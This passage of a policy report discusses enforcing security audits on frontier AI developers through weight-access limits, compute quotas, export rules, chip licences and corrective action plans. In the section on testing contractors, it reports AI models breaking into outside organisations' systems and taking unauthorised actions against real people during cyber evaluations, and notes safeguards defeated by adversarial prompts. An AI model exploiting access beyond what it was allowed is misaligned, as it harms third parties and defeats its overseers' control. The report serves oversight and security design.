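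The US government recently gave up a legal tool for controlling the export of model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for the weights of certain models, which would have let officials require a licence before a company sent them abroad. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and a new rule removed the classification on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials could still try sending a private letter like the one they sent Anthropic in June, but it would raise the same legal doubts.

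### Limiting the developer's own staff

Taking the weights away from the company that trained them would usually be a mistake, because its engineers need them to fix the problems the audit found. A failed audit can instead trigger limits on which employees and systems can access the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The disagreement matters less if most researchers use a restricted software interface that lets them run experiments without copying the model.

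The US government may already have a way to restrict access to new models temporarily. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models, which Trump's June order had called for. The administration has not published the framework, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites reports that models will stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's own employees.

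If the reports are right, the framework would restrict internal use, which a ban on public release does not do. But engineers fixing a flaw during the review would need an exception. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell who would grant one, or what would happen to employees' access if the model failed.

### Partners with early access

Developers give some outside firms access to a powerful model before releasing it to the public, or instead of doing so. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak for cybersecurity defenders. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a small group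 of testers and then to more users through Daybreak Blue.

Vetting these users is worthwhile because models don't always refuse prohibited requests. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of prohibited cyber requests.

A partner that uses the model on the developer's servers never holds the weights, and the developer can cancel its credentials within minutes. This makes partner access the easiest to cut off, but only if the developer knows who is using it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' security, describes a reported breach on the day Glasswing began, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor.

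An audit of a partner should also cover its contractors, and each person should have separate credentials. The developer could then revoke one careless contractor's access without cutting off a hospital or bank that had done nothing wrong.

Cutting off a partner can also leave repairs unfinished. Suppose a software company has used a model to find 200 weaknesses in its products and has repaired 80 of them when its audit lapses. Anyone who has broken into its network might also know about the other 120. The developer should stop the company from using the model to search for new weaknesses but allow supervised use for the remaining repairs.

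### The Irregular tests

Developers also give contractors access to test models for dangerous capabilities, and a contractor's mistake can hurt people outside the test. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Irregular, the security firm involved, had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the model with internet access. The model found a weakness in an outside service, exploited it and made unauthorised changes, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises.

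Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment and described the fault as the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure concerned Claude models that had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

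The mistake happened despite the expertise at Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report on protecting weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Government testers have had trouble too. UK AISI reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the problem was the design of the test, not an accidental connection.

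Before a contractor tests a dangerous model in a supposedly sealed environment, someone else should try to reach the internet from inside that environment. This check might take an afternoon. The contractor should get access to the model only after the environment passes, and should lose access if the environment fails a later check.

A developer could cite a security fault to cut off an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, so an outside body should confirm the fault. In the meantime, the evaluator could continue with work that does not require running the model, such as reading documents and interviewing staff.

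### Five levels of security

Making access to model weights depend on an audit requires a standard that auditors can apply. The best-known scale is RAND's, which has five security levels based on the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a required measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
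| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND intended the lists as benchmarks to inform security teams, and warned that they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a developer might have excellent locks and encryption but have left a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. An auditor who averaged the scores would pass this developer even though a thief could take that copy, so the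 grade should reflect the easiest way to steal the weights.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

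Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of how to reach that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a task force that wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft would keep the weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection and physically limit how fast data could leave.

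The speed limit works because weights are so large. For example, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, long enough to give guards a good chance of noticing. But the limit also hinders developers that train one model across several sites, because they have to move large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, they might have to carry that data between buildings on encrypted drives, and such training may be infeasible.

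### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3 on RAND's scale, so they could probably stop criminals but not a determined state. This is an outside estimate, and a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* says the companies do not publicly state where they stand on the scale.

Some companies have set themselves similar goals. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted a standard meant to protect weights against most attackers, but not against the most sophisticated state programmes or insiders. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, but recommending a level does not show that the company has reached it.

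Anthropic has also begun to use some SL4 measures. Its February 2026 risk report describes limits on outgoing data and a system that lets only approved programs run. Anthropic enforces the data limits through the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of the company's protections to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full text. If thousands of employees can read it, Anthropic has little reason to withhold it from a few auditors.

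OpenAI tightened its security in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its own framework. It restricted the model's test environments, paused development work outside them and strengthened the encryption of the weights, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said the rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. An auditor would still have to determine which attackers those safeguards could stop.

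If a law required SL4 tomorrow, every leading developer would probably fail, and a rule that cut off access for all of them would not last long. A more realistic law would require an audited SL3 now and set a deadline for SL4 based on how dangerous the model is. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests first requiring SL4 or higher for the riskiest models that companies use internally, such as versions without safeguards.

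### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

The idea of using cloud companies to enforce AI rules owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that these companies could protect models, keep records of their largest customers, verify what those customers say about their work, and cut off any that break the rules. A large training run needs thousands of chips for months, so the company renting them out is very unlikely to miss it and can stop it by closing the customer's account.

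The approach has two important limits. A cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses, but usually can't see whether the customer is training a new model or running an old one. It also has no control over developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, which would still have plenty of chips if they lost every cloud contract.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule requiring data centres to check their customers, though for a different purpose. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best US chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. BIS (2026), the department's export bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

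The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip delivered 4×10^14 operations a second, 750 of them would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, so the limit is low enough to prevent training one at any single site. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer's computing over several connected buildings.

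Several features would be useful in a safety gate:

- Suppliers must keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers' owners. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- A later change of use needs new permission, even for chips that are already installed.
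- Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule currently decides who needs a licence by where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so it doesn't screen for safety. A French developer that had failed every audit would be exempt from the licence required of a Chinese firm with excellent safeguards.

The legal basis for restricting rented computing power is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that renting it out was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bureau now says that a 2023 rule already banned much of this business, a claim that National Law Review's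 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery. Congress would have to pass a clear law before the same powers could safely be used to deny computing power to developers that fail a safety audit.

### Security conditions for buying chips

Export licences can also carry security conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department could add an independent audit of weight security to such conditions. It would have most leverage before the chips arrived, so it would do better to approve them in batches. If it approved 10,000 chips and held back the other 25,000 until the buyer passed its audit, a buyer that failed would lose most of its order.

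The US government has abandoned a more general version. The Data Center Validated End-User programme could have let approved data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they met security standards. The November rule ended the programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now mainly have to identify their customers, which reveals little about whether a thief could copy a model from the data centre.

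Chip makers can set their own conditions. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The threshold is crude, because a company with $2 billion in revenue could meet it and still earn up to $980 million from Chinese customers.

Nvidia will also require non-US cloud companies that specialise in AI to install a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for failing them. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company that failed, which would seriously hurt a growing company but have little effect on one that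 already had all the chips it needed.

### Reducing a quota instead of closing the gate

A regulator or cloud company can restrict a developer's access without ending it. The following example, with invented figures, shows what would happen if it reduced the number of chips the developer could use after a failed audit.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5×10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 operations a second. The run would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If the developer could use only 40% of the chips, it would take about 362 days.

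| Chips available | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | None |
| 75,000 | 193 days | 48 days |
| 40,000 | 362 days | 217 days |

The quota gives the developer about seven extra months to repair its safeguards before the new model is finished. The developer still has a strong reason to hurry, because the delay shrinks if it recovers its chips early. If it passed a new audit after 60 days at 40%, it would have done 24 days' work at full speed and would need another 121 days. The run would finish on day 181, only 36 days late.

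The calculation assumes that the developer cannot find chips elsewhere. If it rented equally from four cloud companies and only one cut it off, it would keep 75,000 chips and lose just 48 days. To prevent this, the quota would have to cover the developer's total use, so the cloud companies would have to report to a common authority.

A quota is also the wrong response to some failures. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so 40,000 chips would be more than enough to misuse one. Training more slowly also doesn't make badly protected weights harder to steal. The regulator should use a quota when the audit shows that a company is developing new capabilities faster than it can make them safe, and limit access to the weights when the problem is theft.

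### Publicly funded computing power

Governments could most easily make an audit a condition of receiving computing power they give away. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, serves researchers and teachers based in the United States. The UK's AI Research Resource offers time on supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. The EU's AI Factories give start-ups, small firms and researchers access to European machines. All three select users mainly by who they are, where they are based and what they propose to do, and typically award a fixed amount of time. A programme could therefore add a security condition to its next call for applications without changing existing awards.

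Such a condition would hardly affect the leading developers, because they don't need the machines. Isambard-AI has 5,448 main chips and, at the speed in the quota example, would take more than seven years to complete the same run. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 chips each, so their access rules will matter much more.

A full audit would also be disproportionate for most current users. Ten thousand chip-hours at $2 each are worth $20,000, while an audit of a frontier developer might cost $3 million. Public programmes should ask small projects to confirm a few basic protections, and reserve audits for projects that could produce a frontier model or that want to work with a frontier model's weights.

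### Licences built into the chip

A chip could enforce a quota itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposes that advanced chips carry a secure component that checks for a valid operating licence. In one version, the regulator would sign a digital licence for a set amount of computation. The chip would count its operations and, at the limit, slow down or stop until the owner installed a new licence. This could work without an internet connection and in a developer's own data centre, where no cloud company can intervene.

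There are serious obstacles to making chips stop working unless their licences are renewed. Most chips already in use lack the necessary hardware, and owners have physical possession of their chips and years in which to defeat the controls. Somebody who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker could shut chips down by blocking renewals. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Kill switches might also drive foreign buyers to Chinese chips.

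Checking where a chip is would be less intrusive than controlling whether it runs. According to Lau and colleagues, members of Congress were trying in late 2026 to add parts of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location checks on exported chips. These checks would help to find smuggled chips but not to enforce an audit, because a developer that fails one usually has its chips where they should be. For now, on-chip licences are best suited to research and small trials on new hardware.

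### Shared projects for audited members

Some proposals would use access as a reward for joining a group with common rules. RAND has described an industry consortium that certifies companies with adequate security. If its members shared threat intelligence and secure computing facilities only with each other, a developer that failed its audit would lose access to both without any government order. But the members would also be competitors, and they might set standards to suit themselves or exclude a newcomer.

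*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the idea to countries. An international organisation would certify that a country's regulation of AI met minimum standards. Member countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries chips. The organisation would not have to inspect every company, but a careful developer could be denied chips because its country's regulation did not meet the standards.

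A joint international laboratory would need stricter conditions, because members might expect a share of what it built. If it gave each member a copy of the weights, it could expel a member that failed an audit but could not get the weights back. It should keep the weights in one place and let members use the model remotely, so that an expelled member would lose access. The host country would then have great power over the other members, who would probably want a say in who controlled access.

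Nuclear trade shows that making access conditional on inspection can work well, but that political pressure can win exemptions. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, has generally required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 the group exempted India, which did not meet this condition, after strong American lobbying. A shared AI project would face similar pressure whenever an important country failed its audit.

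### Gatekeepers with something to gain

Cloud companies and chip makers are rarely neutral. Amazon, whose mixed motives made the June freeze harder to interpret, hosts Anthropic's models. Google also hosts them, and it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Such a company would lose rent by cutting off a developer but might gain customers, and outsiders could not be sure which motive had determined its decision.

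A supplier's interests can complicate enforcement, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to US technology, until 23 November 2026.

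Cloud companies should therefore carry out decisions about access but not make them. A regulator or independent panel could decide whether a developer had failed and notify all its hosts at once. The same rules should apply to a host's own models. Otherwise, Google could have to slow Anthropic's training while continuing to train its own models under weaker safeguards. A host should act alone only in an emergency, such as an attack coming from its own machines, and an outsider should review the decision within days.

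Restricting a developer's computing power can speed up a rival, even if the decision is fair. In the quota example, the restricted developer gives up 60,000 chips. If a rival with 100,000 chips and the same plans rents them, its training run takes 90 days instead of 145. Slowing a dangerous project is not worth speeding up a rival whose safeguards are no better.

The regulator could limit rental of the freed chips to developers with a current audit. It could also let the restricted developer keep them for safety research or serving existing customers, but it would have to check that the developer didn't use them for training again. Leaving them idle would be simpler but would cost about $2.9 million a day at $2 per chip-hour.

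### Cutting access without making things worse

A sudden cut-off can also weaken the security it is supposed to protect. A developer given twelve hours' notice that its host will close its account will copy its weights to whatever storage it can find. Each new copy is another target, and the staff who should be guarding it will be busy with the move. If the developer's monitoring systems run on the same account, closing it could also leave staff unable to detect an intruder.

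Customers would suffer too, and even a narrow restriction can interrupt harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop long-running tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Closing a developer's whole account would stop all its customers' tasks at once.

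The host should cut access in stages unless the danger is immediate. It could first refuse new training runs, then reduce the number of chips available for existing ones, and restrict the finished service only if the audit found a danger in it. Throughout, it should leave monitoring, backups and the security team's access in place. The developer and its hosts should agree beforehand where the weights would go if a contract ended, and an auditor should inspect that place before it is needed.

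## Putting the failings right

Fines, suspensions and lost contracts give a developer a reason to repair a fault. The developer usually sets out the repairs in a corrective action plan, a dated list that responds to an adverse finding. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers describe their repairs to their auditor within two weeks, but as introduced, it doesn't clearly require them to carry the repairs out.

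### What a plan has to contain

In an invented example, an IVO finds that a developer's weight storage lacks two-person control, which requires a second person to approve any copying of the weights. The table shows what a complete plan would contain.

| Part of the plan | In this case |
|---|---|
| Finding | Any of 40 engineers can copy the weights alone |
| Cause | The approval system does not cover the emergency account that engineers use during outages |
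| Repair | Every account needs a second person's approval to export weights |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure security, by name |
| Date | 30 June |
| Interim limits | Only six engineers keep access, and any large transfer alerts the security team |
| Test | An outsider with one engineer's credentials tries to copy a dummy file by every known route, including backups |

Truyo's *CA.L2-3.12.2*, which gives guidance for defence contractors, suggests an accountable owner, specific steps, a person responsible for each step, milestones and completion dates. A reader can use these to check whether the work is on schedule, but also needs the cause and the test to judge whether it will solve the problem. Without the cause, the developer in this case might tighten the rules for ordinary accounts and leave the emergency account open.

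The developer and the auditor should agree on the test before the repair starts. Otherwise the developer can see what its work achieves and then choose a test that the repair passes. The interim limits should last until the system passes, even if that is after 30 June.

### The bill's calendar

Suppose the IVO delivers its report on 1 March. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets these latest dates:

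| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department |
| 15 March | 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough |
| 31 March | 30 | The developer reports to the department, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |
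| Any time | – | The department can order a check on the repairs |
| 1 September | 184 | The IVO submits its next full report |

Two weeks is enough time to restrict access to the weights, but perhaps not to find out why the weakness existed. A sensible first plan might therefore set the interim limits at once and commit the developer to identifying the cause by a specific date. If the IVO rejects the plan on 22 March, the developer has nine days before reporting to the department. It can use that time to improve the plan, but the bill doesn't require it to.

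The developer's report to the department must include its safety framework, the IVO's contact details, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion on the developer's plan to fix any failings, but the bill does not list the plan itself. The developer must publish the IVO's report but neither the plan nor the opinion on it, so a customer could learn that the company's safeguards were deficient without learning whether it intended to fix them. The developer should have to publish the plan too, with the same redactions.

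These deadlines apply only to adequacy assessments. After a federal compliance audit, the developer would have to publish the result but would not have to respond to the auditor's recommendations. Illinois doesn't require a plan either.

The deadlines are shorter when new information, a new capability or a major change to a model overturns an earlier conclusion. Suppose the IVO determines on 10 May that its recommended repair is no longer adequate, because the developer has begun sending backups to a site that the approval system can't control. The IVO would have to file a supplemental report by 17 May and say whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The developer would have until 24 May to answer, and the IVO until 31 May to judge the answer. The developer would have to send both to the department by 7 June.

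This time, the department would receive the developer's planned actions as well as the opinion. But the process could take 28 days from the IVO's determination, and the bill doesn't require supplemental reports to be published. Imminent dangers have a faster 72-hour referral, so the slower process matters mainly for serious faults that don't pose an imminent danger.

### Filing a plan and ignoring it

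Suppose the IVO approves the developer's plan in March, but the developer has repaired nothing by 30 June. Under the bill's wording, it has probably committed no violation and would owe no fine, because it was required only to describe what it had done or intended to do. If it had filed the plan a day late, it could have been fined up to $1 million.

Government lawyers could point to section 5(b), which carries a fine and refers to "corrective action obligations under this section". The drafters may therefore have thought they had created a duty to correct failings. But no clause states that duty, and a court would be reluctant to fine a company for breaching an unwritten one. The lawyers could also argue that the developer never meant to do what it described. They would need evidence, such as an internal message from March, because a company can honestly change its mind.

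Some pressure would remain:

- The department could order an assessment of whether the developer had made the recommended repairs. If the developer refused, the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could seek a fine.
- The IVO's September report should record that the weakness was still there, and the developer would have to publish that report.
- If the developer had added two-person control to its safety framework, it would have to comply with it or face the daily fine. It could avoid this by leaving the repair out of the framework, so the IVO should recommend a change to the framework wherever possible.
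- If the danger became imminent, the Secretary could suspend the model.

The IVO would also have its own reason to record the failure, since that record could save its licence if the model later proved unsafe.

The department could strengthen this without new legislation. The bill lets it require additional information in the developer's report, which could include the full plan with dates. A missed date could then trigger a supplemental report, which an IVO must file when it determines that a statement in the developer's report is no longer accurate. A material lie about the plan would also become punishable, because the bill penalises misrepresentations in the developer's report.

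Congress could close the gap by requiring developers to carry out any plan the IVO has judged adequate, by the dates in it, unless the department grants more time.

Defence contractors already have a duty of this kind. The federal security standard they must follow requires them to "develop and implement" plans to correct deficiencies, according to CSF Tools' *03.12.02*. On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced that two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the allegations included failing to implement corrective action plans, and that the government did not identify a specific cyberattack or data breach. The government could seek money for the unfinished corrections because the contracts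 required them.

### The Pentagon's conditional pass

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets a deadline for repairs and penalises contractors that miss it. The programme checks how well contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Its middle level, Level 2, has 110 requirements, most of them worth one, three or five points. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it fails.

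A contractor that meets every requirement receives a final pass. One that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional pass and finish the remaining repairs later, but only if it already meets the most important requirements. Security Boulevard (2026) counts 63 requirements that a contractor must meet on the day of the assessment, leaving 47 that it may be able to defer.

A contractor must repair every failing worth three or five points before it can pass, with one exception. According to the security firm TrustedSec, a contractor that encrypts its data with a method the government hasn't validated loses three points but may fix this later. Some one-point failings must also be repaired before the contractor can pass. RSI Security, which advises contractors, lists several requirements that a contractor must meet whatever its score, including secure external connections, a written security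 plan and physical access controls.

The Pentagon's contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that the contractor can win contracts while its pass is conditional. The contractor has 180 days to fix the items left open and have the fixes confirmed by a second assessment, which covers only those items. If it misses the deadline, its conditional status expires under the Code of Federal Regulations' *32 CFR 170.21* (2024). The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) says the contractor then becomes ineligible for contracts that need the certification and may face sanctions.

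The Pentagon has not yet tried this system at full scale. On 13 July 2026, it suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments widespread from 10 November. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that small suppliers had complained of long waits for assessors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some were reconsidering defence work altogether. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company told a House subcommittee in November that he had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, for preparation, the assessment and any repairs.

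Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves (Mondaq, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, 2026), and the government will carry out some assessments of its own. But a contractor that assesses itself can also confirm its own repairs at the end of the 180 days, and MORSECORP's inflated score shows the risk of relying on that.

The reform is unfinished. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

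Customers can keep up some of the pressure in the meantime. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing the suspended requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5% were undecided. The survey was by Redspin, which works in CMMC assessment and so has an interest in the result. Large customers of an AI developer could similarly write a repair deadline into their contracts, whatever Congress does.

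### One missing control under both systems

CMMC protects government information, not model weights, but suppose an assessor applied Level 2 to the developer in the invented case. No Level 2 requirement names two-person control. The closest is separation of duties, a one-point requirement meant to prevent one person from doing serious harm alone. The assessor might instead decide that too many engineers had access they didn't need, which would violate a three-point requirement.

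If the developer met every other requirement, it would score 109 and pass conditionally under the first reading, but score 107 and not pass under the second. Another company could fail 22 deferrable one-point requirements, score 88 and still pass conditionally. These rules are a reasonable way to stop a company from offsetting a serious weakness with good results elsewhere, but they depend on the points reflecting the real danger. A standard for AI developers should make two-person control over model weights a separate requirement and not let developers defer it without strict interim limits.

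The next table assumes that the developer receives a conditional pass on 1 March and that outside assessments are in use.

| | FRONTIER Act | Pentagon certification |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the repair | Whatever date the developer proposes, if any | 28 August |
| Who checks it | The same IVO, normally by 1 September; the department can order an earlier check | An accredited outside assessor, by 28 August |
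| If the repair is late | Another adverse report and another plan | The conditional pass expires |

The last possible checks are only four days apart, but the Pentagon's contractor loses something automatically, while under the bill an official has to decide to act.

A uniform 180 days is still a poor deadline for AI. It is far too long to leave 40 people able to copy valuable weights, but it might be too short to rebuild a data centre's network. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major model releases came about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer could replace a faulty model before its repair was due and carry the fault over to the new one. Setting a separate deadline for each finding would be better, perhaps two days for limiting access to the weights and four months for rebuilding the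 approval system.

### How repairs go wrong

A developer may fix the failures an auditor found without fixing their cause. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 prompts asking a model for help with a biological weapon, and 50 succeed. The developer trains the model to refuse those 50, and none succeed when the auditor repeats the test. The auditor then writes 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, and 45 succeed. The problem looked solved when the auditor repeated the test, but the success rate on new prompts is still 4.5%, down from 5%.

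A large gap between results on the old test and a new one is therefore the clearest sign of this failure. Auditors should keep some of their prompts secret and write others after the repair. When they retest weight storage, they should try routes they did not use the first time. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways round its safeguards. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, so an auditor should retest a repaired model more often than a repaired approval system.

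Other plans fail because they have no dates. A developer could truthfully write "We are strengthening access controls" in every report for five years. The bill's wording, which covers actions the developer "intends to take", would allow that answer, though an IVO could refuse to call it adequate. An outsider can spot the problem when the same finding is marked "in progress" in successive reports, or when every date is postponed by six months just before the next audit. Each report should show the original date next to the current one and explain any change.

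The third problem comes from the bill itself, which has the IVO recommend a repair, judge the developer's plan for it and then assess the result in its next report. If the recommendation was poor, the IVO has to criticise its own advice, possibly in front of a client it hopes to keep. For the same reason, American accounting rules try to prevent auditors from auditing their own work. The warning sign would be an IVO that almost never finds fault with repairs it suggested, especially if a second team does find faults in them.

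The department can order extra assessments, and could use that power to have a different IVO check the most serious repairs. An IVO can also reduce the conflict by recommending a result instead of a design. For example, if it asks the developer to ensure that no single person can copy the weights, it can later test whether that is true without having to defend software it recommended. It may still need to give more specific advice to a developer that doesn't know how to solve the problem.

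An internal audit team could monitor the repairs between the IVO's visits. Gomez and colleagues propose teams that report directly to the board and can examine weight protection, access controls and the company's release decisions. Such a team could check every week whether the six-engineer limit was still in place, which an outside auditor would rarely do. But its members would still be employees and might hesitate to embarrass a senior colleague. The researchers suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, which would help if the specialists could raise concerns directly with the board.

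### Should repairs be compulsory?

Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, doubts that outside testing is enough. Testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The article lists whether companies should have to fix every problem an audit finds as a question for the new Congress, but it does not say that Bogen wants this.

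The main argument for compulsory repairs is that a developer pays for the whole repair but suffers only part of the harm if it does nothing. If an audit ends in a recommendation, the developer can also choose to leave a documented danger unrepaired. The two-person control case is a good example because the repair is cheap compared with the value of the weights, and the main obstacle is probably that engineers find the extra approval annoying.

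There are also good reasons to leave repairs to the developer. In the earlier example, one in three first findings was mistaken, and a compulsory repair for a fault that doesn't exist wastes time engineers could spend on real ones. A repair can create a new danger. If the monitoring system fails at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep, strict two-person control might keep it off until morning. The company's engineers are more likely to foresee this than an auditor who visits twice a year.

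Compulsory repairs could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If an IVO dictated a repair that failed, the developer would blame the IVO, which the bill protects from most lawsuits. The developer is easier to hold responsible when it chose the repair itself.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. At its reported revenue, Anthropic needs less than two minutes to take in the $200,000 quoted to the five-person defence contractor. The same rules could be a serious burden for a small developer, and a paper Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats" that protect established companies. The shortage of assessors that troubled defence contractors could affect AI developers of any size. If only two or three IVOs had licences, a developer might finish a repair on time and then wait months for someone to confirm it. The deadline should stop running once the developer has asked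 for the test, provided the interim limits stay in place.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the government decides what must be safe, and by when, while the developer decides how. US aviation works roughly like this. When the Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue a binding directive that specifies the repair and the deadline. An airline can use another method if the agency approves it.

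The department could require the invented developer to ensure by 30 June that no single person can copy the weights. The developer could choose the software and keep two people on call for emergencies. If it thought the finding was wrong, it could ask for a second IVO to examine the storage system within 30 days. Access would stay limited to six engineers in the meantime, so the developer would gain little by disputing a finding it knew to be correct.

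## Letting a developer back

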